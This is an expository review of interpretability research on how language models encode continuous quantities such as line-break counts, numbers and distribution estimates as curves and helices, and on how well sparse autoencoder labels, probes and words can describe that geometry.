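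In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a character-count curve in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 5, the curve resembles a helix, the shape of a corkscrew, and three dimensions account for 96.8% of the variance among the average activations. Removing those dimensions greatly increased line-break errors. The team then trained the model only to bring these activations closer to a perfect helix, without scoring its line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

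However, copying the improved helix coordinates back into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Training on the geometry must have changed other things the task depends on. The helix plays a role in line breaking, but position on it is only part of the state that produces the answer.

### Numbers on a helix

A character count is something the model has to infer. Numbers written in the text pose a different problem, because arithmetic needs exact values. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that three models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent a number a as

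h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C assigns each of these nine coordinates a direction in activation space. The first coordinate grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, where its position repeats every T steps. The result is like an ordinary helix, but with four circles sharing the line instead of one.

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full real activation. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. The four circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so the line contributed little. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order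 had no comparable effect.

On such a representation, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. For 27 + 38, the angles are:

| Cycle length | Angle of 27 | Angle of 38 | Sum of the angles | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | Its last digit is 5 |
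| 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | Its last two digits are 65 |

The cycle of 100 gives 65 in principle, but 64 and 66 are each only 3.6° from 65 on that cycle, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. On the cycle of 10 they are 36° away, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit. The line distinguishes 65 from 165, which has the same angle on all four cycles.

The model stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so adding angles takes some multiplication:

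cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

On the cycle of 10, this gives (−0.309)(0.309) − (−0.951)(−0.951) = −1, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use identities of this kind. They could not isolate the calculation, but they showed where it happens. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer.

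The helix explains addition better than it explains some other tasks. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the fitted helix restored less of the right answer than nine principal components did. GPT-J's number activations therefore contain something useful that the formula leaves out.

A repeating pattern may come from the statistics of text, as the circle of months does, without making a number's value easy to read. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including simple word embeddings and even a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an older type of network, an LSTM, on the same data. A linear probe could read a number's last digit well from the transformer but no better than chance from the LSTM, even though the LSTM had the stronger cycle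 of 10.

### Numbers digit by digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first examined models' errors and found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored a sum as a single, slightly noisy quantity, its answers should more often be off by 1 or 2. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit.

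The researchers then trained probes to place each digit on its own circle of ten positions. Combining the digits gave the correct complete number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, the same method was rarely correct more than 20% of the time. A probe that placed all the numbers up to 2,000 on a single large circle was correct less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Flipping the 7, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would match the intended one 0.1% of the time. The digit circles evidently affect the answer, but the low rate of exact results means the model may also represent the number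 in other ways.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence that models also calculate digits separately. They identified groups of MLP neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds, and replaced one group's activity with its activity from a different sum. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, so copying the units group's activity from the second sum into the first should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, this changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were much lower in the 70B model. The main experiments left out sums that require carrying.

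These findings conflict with the helix less than they first appear to. Both accounts describe the same circle for the last digit, the cycle of 10, but they differ on the tens digit. A tens-digit circle puts every number from 60 to 69 at 216° and 70 at 252°, whereas the cycle of 100 moves forward by 3.6° with each number. But a probe for the tens digit could succeed even if the model had only the smooth cycle. After a fixed rotation of 16.2°, every number on the cycle of 100 is within 16.2° of its tens digit's position. Those positions are 36° apart, so without noise, rounding to the nearest one gives the right digit.

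The pattern of errors also fits both accounts. An error of 10 leaves the cycles of 2, 5 and 10 unchanged and moves the cycle of 100 by 36°. An error of 100 leaves all four cycles unchanged and affects only the line. A model with a helix could therefore make the mistakes Levy and Geva observed. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a kind of generalised helix, with cycles of 10, 100 and so on.

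Models can represent a number's exact value even though no single circle holds it precisely enough. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes that combine many waves of different lengths. Across six models, these probes usually recovered the exact number with over 90% accuracy, including from sentences about medicine, cooking and dates.

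Disagreement remains about how models add numbers. In 27 + 38, separate digit circuits would compute 7 + 8 and 2 + 3, and then need a carry to turn the 5 in the tens place into a 6. Adding angles on the cycle of 100 gives 65 without a separate carry. The neuron swaps favour separate digits, while the 28 shared neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B divide into groups by cycle. A model could combine the two methods. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites evidence that in long additions, noise can push a hidden carry signal across a digit boundary and make the result off by one. This suggests that even digit-by-digit calculation depends on a graded quantity inside the model.

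### An estimate with two coordinates

In line breaking and arithmetic, the correct value is a whole number, but *The Shape of Beliefs* describes a model's estimate of a quantity that can vary continuously. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, which shows that the model had estimated the distribution's mean and spread.

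When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 around a mean of 500 gave a second curve, at right angles to the first. Probes identified a list's mean from nine possible values with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. The researchers found similar curves in other Llama models and in two other model families.

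They then tried to move the model's estimate from a mean of 300 to one of 500. The usual steering method adds part of the difference between two average activations, here those for 300 and 700. This moves the activation along a straight line that leaves the curve. The model's predictions reached an average of 500 but became much more spread out than the intended distribution. Steering along the difference between two probe directions failed in a similar way. Steering along a smooth curve fitted through the averages kept the spread close to 100.

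Steering along the straight line changed both the mean and the spread of the estimate, although the researchers meant to change only the mean. Anyone who checked only the average prediction would have concluded that the steering worked. The mean and spread are also hard to separate in general. When the researchers tried to predict the activation for any mean and spread by adding movements along the two curves, the predictions did not match the real activations.

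A state can be off the curve for a fixed spread and still be natural. When the researchers switched a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's average prediction adjusted quickly. Its predictions became more spread out, then narrowed again over about 300 tokens. The model moved off the curve on its own when the change in its input warranted uncertainty. All these experiments used lists of numbers, and the researchers do not claim that beliefs expressed in ordinary language have the same geometry.

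### More than a name to report

These cases test verbal reports better than weekdays do, although they are not all continuous in the same sense. The estimated mean of a list of numbers can be 500, 510 or 507.3, so intermediate points on that curve have a clear meaning. Character counts are whole numbers, but an ordinary line of text passes through each count in turn, and the typical error of five characters suggests that the activations for neighbouring counts overlap. Numbers in a sum are more like weekdays in one respect, because a model has to keep 27 and 28 apart and the points between them have no use in adding whole numbers. Counts and numbers might also have preferred positions, like the weekday spokes, that averages and smooth curves hide.

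Even if they do, a name is no longer enough for a report. For the count in the "aluminum" example, the report needs a number and a margin, such as "about 42 characters into the line". For the estimate, it needs two numbers, such as "around 500, give or take 100". English can express both. A short phrase such as "near the end of a line" would lose information that the model uses, since "aluminum" fits when ten characters are left but has to go on the next line when only eight are.

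## What a set of labelled features keeps and loses of a curve

A common way to put activations into words is to list SAE features with their labels and strengths. Such a list rarely gives a position in a single phrase like "about 42 characters into the line", though English can express it that way. As with the weekday circle, an SAE covers a curve with many directions, which researchers call tiling. Each direction is active on one stretch of the curve, overlaps with its neighbours and gets a label such as "about 40 characters into the line".

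### Why an SAE tiles a curve

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 available directions on points from a circle. The directions spread around the circle, and the more an SAE had, the shorter the arc on which each was active.

The sparsity penalty is again the cause. Suppose an SAE rebuilds each point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, using only the two nearest of n evenly spaced directions. The two strengths then add up, on average, to

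tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The sum is 1.27 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. The penalty is proportional to this sum, so extra directions always lower it, but by less and less.

An SAE has a fixed number of directions, so any it uses for a common curve are unavailable for rarer concepts, which then get no label. In one deliberately unfavourable simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million directions used so many on a single common curve that it found only 3 million features. The researchers do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When their artificial points also varied in distance from the centre, as real weekday activations do, the SAEs did not tile the shape, and extra directions soon stopped helping.

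### Reading a position from two strengths

Suppose that one feature peaks at 40 characters and the next at 50, that their directions are 30° apart, and that the curve between them is an arc of a circle. For a count c between 40 and 50, the strengths that rebuild the activation are

z₄₀ = sin(3°·(50 − c)) / sin 30° and z₅₀ = sin(3°·(c − 40)) / sin 30°

| True count | Strength of "about 40 characters" | Strength of "about 50 characters" | Average of 40 and 50, weighted by strength |
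|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 42.0 |
| 45 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 45.0 |
| 48 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 48.0 |

The weighted average is within 0.05 characters of the true count everywhere on this stretch. Without the strengths, the list contains the same two labels for every count from 41 to 49. On a 50-character line, that leaves anywhere from one to nine characters, so the labels don't show whether a six-character word will fit.

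The labels also omit the overall size of the strengths. Halving both strengths leaves the weighted average unchanged but moves the activation towards the centre. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this distance from the centre as the model's confidence in its count.

Their "aluminum" example shows how the labels of real features can mislead. On the last word before the decision, two count features were active. One seemed to respond to counts from 35 to 55 and the other to counts from 45 to 65. Combining those descriptions would place the count between 45 and 55, but it was 42. The ranges also get wider at higher counts, so labels become vaguer towards the end of a long line.

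### Nine concepts in Llama

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues measured how SAEs represent nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B: colour, temperature, age, geography, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. For concepts like age, they filled in a template such as "They are 37 years old" with different values and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19. They trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each, and used those with an FVE above 0.85 in the main analysis.

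The paper distinguishes three ways to represent a curve:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of directions spans the whole curve, and all of them are active for every value.
- **Shattering:** each direction covers its own stretch, and different directions are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** several redundant directions are active on each stretch, in overlapping groups. The total is often about ten times the number of dimensions the curve bends through.

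Capture is the tidiest result for someone studying geometry, but it would give the worst labels. A direction that is active for all seven days can only have a label like "day of the week", so a reader would have to get the position from the strengths. Shattering gives the most informative labels, because each one names a value.

The team first trained SAEs on artificial data where each point combined four shapes from a known set of 48. Changing the number of directions that could be active at once moved the SAEs through all three regimes. Capture was best when that number was near four.

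For Llama, the researchers selected features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation in a concept, and rebuilt the activations from the selected features alone. If an SAE had captured a curve, the FVE would have levelled off once the number of features matched the number of dimensions the curve bends through, but it kept rising well beyond that point. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs preserve the geometry but dilute it. The result is an average over concepts and SAE designs, so it could hide individual cases in which an SAE came closer to capturing a curve.

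For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned features for the last digit, which become active every ten years, and features that carry information about the decade. These could be labelled, for example, "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s", which together identify 1987 exactly. But 1989 and 1990 would share neither kind of label, although they are neighbours, while 1979 and 1989 would share the label for their last digit. For weekdays, features responded selectively to individual days. If the days are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, the label "Wednesday" gives the full position and omits only the degree of commitment.

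The labels also depend on the SAE. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, individual directions matched poorly, but the features' joint activity on a given curve matched well. Two research groups could therefore publish different lists of labels for the same geometry.

### Which labels belong together

Nothing in a list of labels says which features cover the same curve. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues tested this approach on features for colours, days and temperature, and it failed to separate the three concepts. Grouping features by when they are active worked better. One such method fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

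p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two features cover the same curve.

The comparison used only three features per concept, so it does not contradict the earlier success with weekdays. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

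### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a family of features and a curve can be two descriptions of the same thing. The ten features that nearly trace Haiku's count curve came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Only two or three are active at a time. Apart from a small reconstruction error, the features' strengths and directions describe the count completely, regardless of how good their labels are.

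The feature description has what Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". If ten features represent the count and another ten the line width, fully describing how one attention head compares them may take 100 pairwise interactions. The same comparison is a single rotation when described in terms of the curves.

The curve gives a simpler account than the features, but finding it takes a lot of researcher time. The team began with probes and made little progress. They did not know that the model keeps line width separate from the current count, or that it stores the width only at line breaks, and their probes were designed to find a single straight line. They identified the right quantities by using the features. They expect the geometric approach to be harder for concepts that have no obvious scale.

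The researchers saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but the texts that activated them did not show how they differed. This became clear only when the researchers measured the features on synthetic text with known line lengths. Labels are ordinarily based on such example texts, so many of these features could easily have received the same one. A label like "about 40 characters into the line" comes from an experiment by someone who already suspected that the model was counting.

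### Looking for the whole curve

Other methods look for the curve directly, but they require a person to know more in advance. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts with activations x whose concept values z are known, such as song titles with their release dates. An ordinary linear probe would try to predict the date itself. Modell's Manifold Probe searches for the function of the date that a linear reading can predict best. It minimises

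Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + penalties for large weights and for a wiggly f

while keeping the variance of f at 1, so that f cannot simply be zero. It then looks for another function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. On the ideal weekday ring, the first two would be a sine and a cosine wave. A regression finds the direction uₖ that goes with each function, and the curve is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

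Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The resulting curve roughly separates the decades, although linear readings predicted the functions that separate them with an R² of only 0.34 to 0.44. Adding points on the curve to the activation at the end of a title moved the model's answer towards a chosen year with some success, mostly in the first half of the network.

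The user has to supply a known value for every example and a family of functions to search. For the largest models, the method may need tens of thousands of examples. The mathematics assumes that the value is independent of everything else the activation represents, which is doubtful for release dates, since musical styles change over time. Because the functions are smooth, the probe also fits a continuous curve across any gaps. That matters less for release dates, which fill the range densely, than for weekdays.

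Tiblias and colleagues ask the user to propose the shape as well. In their method, supervised multi-dimensional scaling, a formula gives the distance d that two values should have if the concept forms, say, a circle. The method then finds a linear map W that brings the distances between activations as close as possible to those distances. A score called stress measures the mismatch on new examples:

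S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

The researchers compared seven candidate shapes and preferred the one with the lowest stress. That shape could depend on the question. In stories about people with different birthdays, the dates formed a circle at the end of the prompt when the question was about who came first, and clusters when it was about who was born in a particular season. A permanent label such as "dates, arranged in a circle" would therefore be wrong for some prompts. The dimensions that the method found also affect the answer. Adding noise to them lowered Llama's accuracy, while equal noise in an equally large random set of dimensions had no detectable effect.

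This method can only test shapes that someone has already thought of. The scores were often so close that the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to settle the ranking. A logarithmic scale fitted lengths of time best, but the researchers had spaced their examples logarithmically, so they could not rule out that this spacing had produced the result.

Block-sparse featurizers, described in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), need no known values. They replace each single direction with a block of several, which is active or inactive as a whole and has its own coordinates. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), one block with three coordinates reconstructed a helix that an ordinary SAE tiled with many features. Such a block could have a single label, "characters so far on this line", and its coordinates would give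 the number once someone had worked out how to convert them. But *Structuring Sparsity* developed the method for images and says it would probably not suit language without changes. Jerpelea (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, also found that blocks still tile curves, and proposed a modified version of the method.

### What labels, strengths and directions each carry

| Content | Labels of the active features | Strengths | Directions |
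|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The stretch, or the exact value if the features single it out | The point within the stretch, if one knows where each feature peaks | Nothing, since they are the same for every input |
| Distances | Only what the words imply to a reader | Which stretches are neighbours, where they overlap | Nearby relations, less reliable for distant values |
| Shape | Nothing, unless a label describes it | Often recoverable from many inputs | Recoverable with the activations or strengths |
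| Role | Nothing | Nothing without an intervention | Nothing alone, but they make steering possible |

A reader of the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" knows from the calendar that the days are neighbours, and would know this even if the model stored them in random order. The features' activation strengths provide evidence about the model itself. If the features for 40 and 50 characters are often active together and those for 40 and 100 never are, the first two probably cover adjoining parts of the curve. This works less well for weekdays. Features that are never active together may belong to the same group, but that alone does not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

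The directions can supply that order, although the angles between them can be misleading over longer distances. Gurnee and colleagues found the same ringing among their feature directions as in the curve itself. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the geometry most faithfully by projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by a group of directions, and less faithfully by using the strengths as coordinates.

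The feature directions are only a starting point for learning how the model uses the curve. Pushing an activation along one feature's direction usually moves it off the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single SAE features often works poorly. If steering with one labelled feature fails, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not use the curve.

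## How much of a geometry words can carry in principle

A label such as "about 40 characters into the line" covers a whole stretch of a curve. To find the least precision such labels must lose, one can ignore the model and treat a report as a code. A writer sees a point on the curve and sends one of N words. A reader who knows which stretch each word covers then guesses the point, and the loss is the distance between the guess and the original point.

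### Rounding a circle to a few words

Suppose that every point on a circle of radius 1 is equally likely and that N words divide it into equal arcs. For the arc from −π/N to π/N, the reader's best guess is the average of all its points. By symmetry, this average lies on the line through the middle of the arc. Its distance from the centre is the average of cos θ over the arc:

r = sin(π/N) / (π/N)

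The average squared distance between the points of an arc and their own average is 1 − r². A reader with no word at all would do best to guess the centre, with an average squared error of 1. The word therefore recovers this share of the variance:

FVE = r² = (sin(π/N) / (π/N))²

Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury (2018), in *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization*, proved that no other set of N guesses does better.

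| Number of words | Variance kept | Largest error | Largest error if the circle were a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.5% | 90° | 42 hours |
| 4 | 81.1% | 45° | 21 hours |
| 7 | 93.5% | 25.7° | 12 hours |
| 12 | 97.7% | 15° | 7 hours |
| 24 | 99.4% | 7.5° | 3.5 hours |
| 360 | 99.997% | 0.5° | 14 minutes |

Seven words keep about 93.5% of the variance, but the guess can still be off by as much as 25.7 degrees. If the weekday ring represented the time of the week continuously, the report would be "Tuesday" both at one in the morning and at eleven at night. The report would lose all variation within a day, which makes up only 6.5% of the total. The complete loss of a distinction is therefore possible even when the FVE is high, whether a person or a trained decoder writes the report. If the activations sit at only seven points, as Gupta and colleagues argue for weekdays, the seven words lose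 nothing.

For seven words, the best guesses lie slightly inside the circle, at 0.967 of its radius. Requiring the guesses to lie on the circle lowers the share kept only from 93.46% to 93.35%, according to a formula in *Constrained quantization for probability distributions* (2023).

If a straight line is divided into N equal stretches, naming the stretch a point falls in keeps 1 − 1/N² of the variance in position. Five phrases running from "at the start" to "near the end" would therefore keep 96% of the variance in position on a 50-character line, but they would often be too imprecise to tell whether the next word fits.

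Real vocabularies also divide their curves unevenly, which makes them worse codes. If one of the seven words covered half the circle and the other six split the rest equally, the share kept would drop from 93.5% to about 69%.

### Digits and a shared origin

The limit on N disappears once the writer can use numbers. Whole degrees amount to 360 words, and each further decimal place divides the largest error by ten and the lost variance by a hundred. A report like "102.9 degrees" can be made as precise as needed by adding digits, so precision alone doesn't prevent a writer from putting a position into words.

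A model's numbers also have limited precision, so a text could state them in finitely many digits. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) gives the example of a vector with 2,048 entries of 16 bits each, which could hold 32,768 bits, or roughly 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. The paper is about packing text into vectors, but the calculation also works in reverse, so about four pages of text could in principle specify every bit of such a vector. However, nobody could understand those pages, and expressibility as defined earlier requires a text that a reader can understand.

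"102.9 degrees" is short and readable, but to use it a reader has to know which plane of the activation space the circle lies in, where its centre is, how large it is, where zero is and which way the angles run. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the plane's two directions and the circle's centre already take 12,288 numbers. The writer has to send these, though only once. They wouldn't carry over to another model, since separately trained models need not use the same axes. The word "Wednesday" doesn't require sending these numbers because writer and reader already share a calendar.

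An easier way to identify an activation is to quote the prompt that produced it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation at their last token. The proof relies on the fact that a transformer with smooth components depends smoothly on its weights. For any two different prompts, the weights that would make them collide, meaning produce the same activation, form a set of zero volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area. Random initial weights have probability zero of landing in that set, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. Someone could still create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical vectors or by rounding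 the numbers coarsely.

The description "the layer-8 activation at the end of 'The train leaves on Tuesday'" identifies one point exactly for anyone who can run the same model. Nikolaou and colleagues also reversed the process, with an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. It works token by token, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed activation.

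This way of naming covers only points that some prompt produces, so a point that researchers construct between those for Tuesday and Wednesday may have no such name. It also doesn't explain the geometry, because the reader gets thousands of numbers and still has to find the ring in them.

### The expressibility gap

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) argues for a more basic limit. In this account, a model's activations lie on a smooth surface that a finite vocabulary can cover only coarsely. Natural language would then only approximate a richer internal meaning.

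The argument starts from how a model chooses its next token. At the final layer, every token t in the vocabulary gets a score, called a logit, which depends linearly on the activation h:

ℓₜ(h) = wₜ·h + bₜ

The surface divides into regions according to which token scores highest. The margin m(h) is the highest score minus the second highest, so it is zero on the border between two regions. For a small threshold ε, the expressibility gap is the set of activations with a margin below ε, and η(ε) is the share of the surface this set occupies.

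Mabrok derives two results. One concerns the size of the gap:

η(ε) ≈ ε · A / (λ · V)

Here V is the volume of the surface, A is the total size of the borders between regions, and λ measures how steeply the margin rises away from a border. The other result is a lower bound on D, the average squared distance between an activation and the point that represents its token:

D ≥ c · ν · (V/N)^(2/k)

N is the number of tokens, k is the intrinsic dimension of the surface, ν is the lowest density of activations on it, and c depends only on k. The proof is a packing argument. N regions share the volume V, the most compact region of a given volume is a ball, and the total error is smallest when all the balls are the same size. The last step leaves an extra factor V, which Mabrok absorbs into the constant.

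With that factor kept, the bound for evenly spread points on a circle (k = 1, V = 2π, c = 1/12) is π²/(3N²). For seven words this is 0.067, very close to the 0.065 lost in the earlier calculation, which measured distances in a straight line instead of along the arc. The theorem essentially extends the rounding calculation to more dimensions.

Rounding takes many more tokens when there are more dimensions. Halving D multiplies the number of tokens needed by 2^(k/2), which is about 1.4 on a curve (k = 1) but about 33 million when k = 50.

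#### The evidence from small models

Mabrok tested six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on about 1,800 activations per layer from Wikipedia text. The estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at 19 to 22 in the middle layers of all six, although their activations have 768 to 2,048 entries. Between 40 and 51% of text positions had a margin below 0.5. The formula for η predicts that the gap grows in proportion to ε, which would give a slope of 1 on a log-log plot. The measured slopes ranged from 0.873 to 1.117.

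The slopes agree with the theorem but give it little support, because for almost any smooth distribution of margins that includes values near zero, the share below ε grows in proportion to ε, whether or not the activations lie on a smooth surface. The experiment also counted positions in text, while the theorem is about volume. Nobody has yet measured D, so the lower bound has not been tested empirically.

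A small margin also probably doesn't mean that something cannot be expressed. At a margin of 0.5, the top token is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as the runner-up. That happens whenever two words would do almost equally well, as "big" and "large" often do. A sentence such as "the next word is probably 'big' or 'large'" describes this state. The margin compares only two tokens, and in the six models it correlated only weakly with the overall uncertainty of the prediction (−0.16 to −0.23).

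#### From one token to a text

The lower bound applies to a single token, but a report can contain many. A vocabulary of N tokens allows N^L texts of length L. If each text could stand for a different point, the bound would shrink in proportion to N^(−2L/k). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 20, each additional token would reduce the bound about threefold, and ten would reduce it 50,000-fold, so a single sentence could make it negligible, though never zero.

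So the theorem limits what one word can convey, but it puts no meaningful limit on long texts. The practical difficulty is the same as with digits. Most sequences of ten tokens are not sentences, and a reader would need to know which point each sequence stands for. Whether a text can express an activation depends far more on how much the writer and reader have agreed on beforehand than on the size of the vocabulary.

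### Rebuilding a shape from comparisons

Some reports need no agreed coordinates. One can ask how similar Wednesday is to each of the other days instead of asking where it is. Psychologists have long used such judgments to study how people represent colours or sounds, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends the same approach for language models. Multidimensional scaling turns the judgments into a map by placing points so that their distances match the reported dissimilarities as closely as possible.

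The ideal weekday ring shows why this works. Seven days form 21 pairs with only three different distances: 0.87 for days one step apart, 1.56 for two steps and 1.95 for three. Multidimensional scaling squares the distances and converts them into a table of dot products. On this ring, the dot product for two days is 1 minus half their squared distance, which gives 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, the cosines of the angles between the days. The two strongest patterns in the table are a sine and a cosine wave, and plotting each day by its values on the two waves recovers the circle.

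The map can come out rotated or reflected because the judgments contain no information about where the ring lies in activation space. Of the four kinds of content set out earlier, a relational report can carry distances and shape, but not current position or role.

#### Colours and musical notes

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tried this on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described each stimulus in text, such as a colour by its hex code (the six-character code used on web pages), and asked the models to rate the similarity of each pair between 0 and 1. Every prompt included the same three example pairs with human ratings. They collected ten ratings per pair from each model and compared the averages with human judgments.

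| Domain | Best correlation with human judgments | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For pitch and consonants, the team could also check how well two halves of the human participants agreed. The correlations were 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so the models did about as well as people could be expected to.

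Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour judgments produced the colour wheel. For pitch, the ratings covered 25 notes over two octaves and had a clear peak at 12 semitones, or one octave. Scaling GPT-3's ratings gave a helix with one turn per octave. The researchers first averaged the ratings over all pairs of notes the same distance apart, which made the helix more regular than the raw data would have. This averaging cannot create the peak at the octave.

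GPT-4's colour wheel seems to have come mostly from text, although the model was also trained on images. Its correlation was higher than the average of the other two models by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for pitch, where images should not help.

People, too, can usually tell apart more shades than they have everyday names for. In a second experiment, Marjieh and colleagues asked 103 English and 51 Russian speakers to sort 330 colour samples under 15 names, an average of 22 samples per name. The Russian speakers divided the range that English calls blue, most often choosing "siniy" for 29 samples and "goluboy" for 26. The experiment shows how coarse names are, but it did not measure which samples people could tell apart, and the fixed list ruled out phrases such as "slightly greenish blue". Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*,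 go further and argue that no word, colour sample or code can reproduce an experience in full. Their argument is philosophical and relies on others' estimates of how quickly people take in and report information. For colour at least, people can close part of the gap by comparing two samples or quoting a hex code, which distinguishes more than 16 million colours.

#### Numbers as quantities and as strings

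Similarity judgments about numbers were less tidy. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate the similarity of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, using a million prompts per model. They then tried to predict the ratings from two measures of distance. The first treats numbers as quantities and is roughly 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart but 800 and 900 are only 0.11 apart. The second, edit distance, treats numbers as strings and counts how many digits must change, so 100 and 200 are one step apart.

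The two measures together explained 72.6% of the variance in the ratings, averaged over the models. Quantity alone explained about 61% and edit distance alone about 21%. The share explained by edit distance alone rose to 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as strings and fell to 16% when it marked them as integers.

The string component can lead to mistakes. The researchers told the models that they needed a compound at 785 parts per million and could choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares two digits with the target. On three-digit problems of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02% of the time.

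Neither component looks much like the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in Llama's activations for addition. The string component may be related to the helix, since 27 and 37 differ by one digit and also have the same angle on the cycles of 2, 5 and 10. But judging similarity is a different task from addition, and the model may use a different method for each.

### Whose geometry the comparisons describe

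A map made from similarity ratings shows how a model answers questions about similarity, but its distances may not match those between the model's activations. In the number study, Marjieh and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 8B with probes at layer 25, at the token just before the rating. The probes' output correlated at 0.92 with the distance between the numbers as quantities and at 0.65 with their edit distance, so information about both distances was present when the model produced its rating. This does not show that the activations for the numbers themselves lie at those distances.

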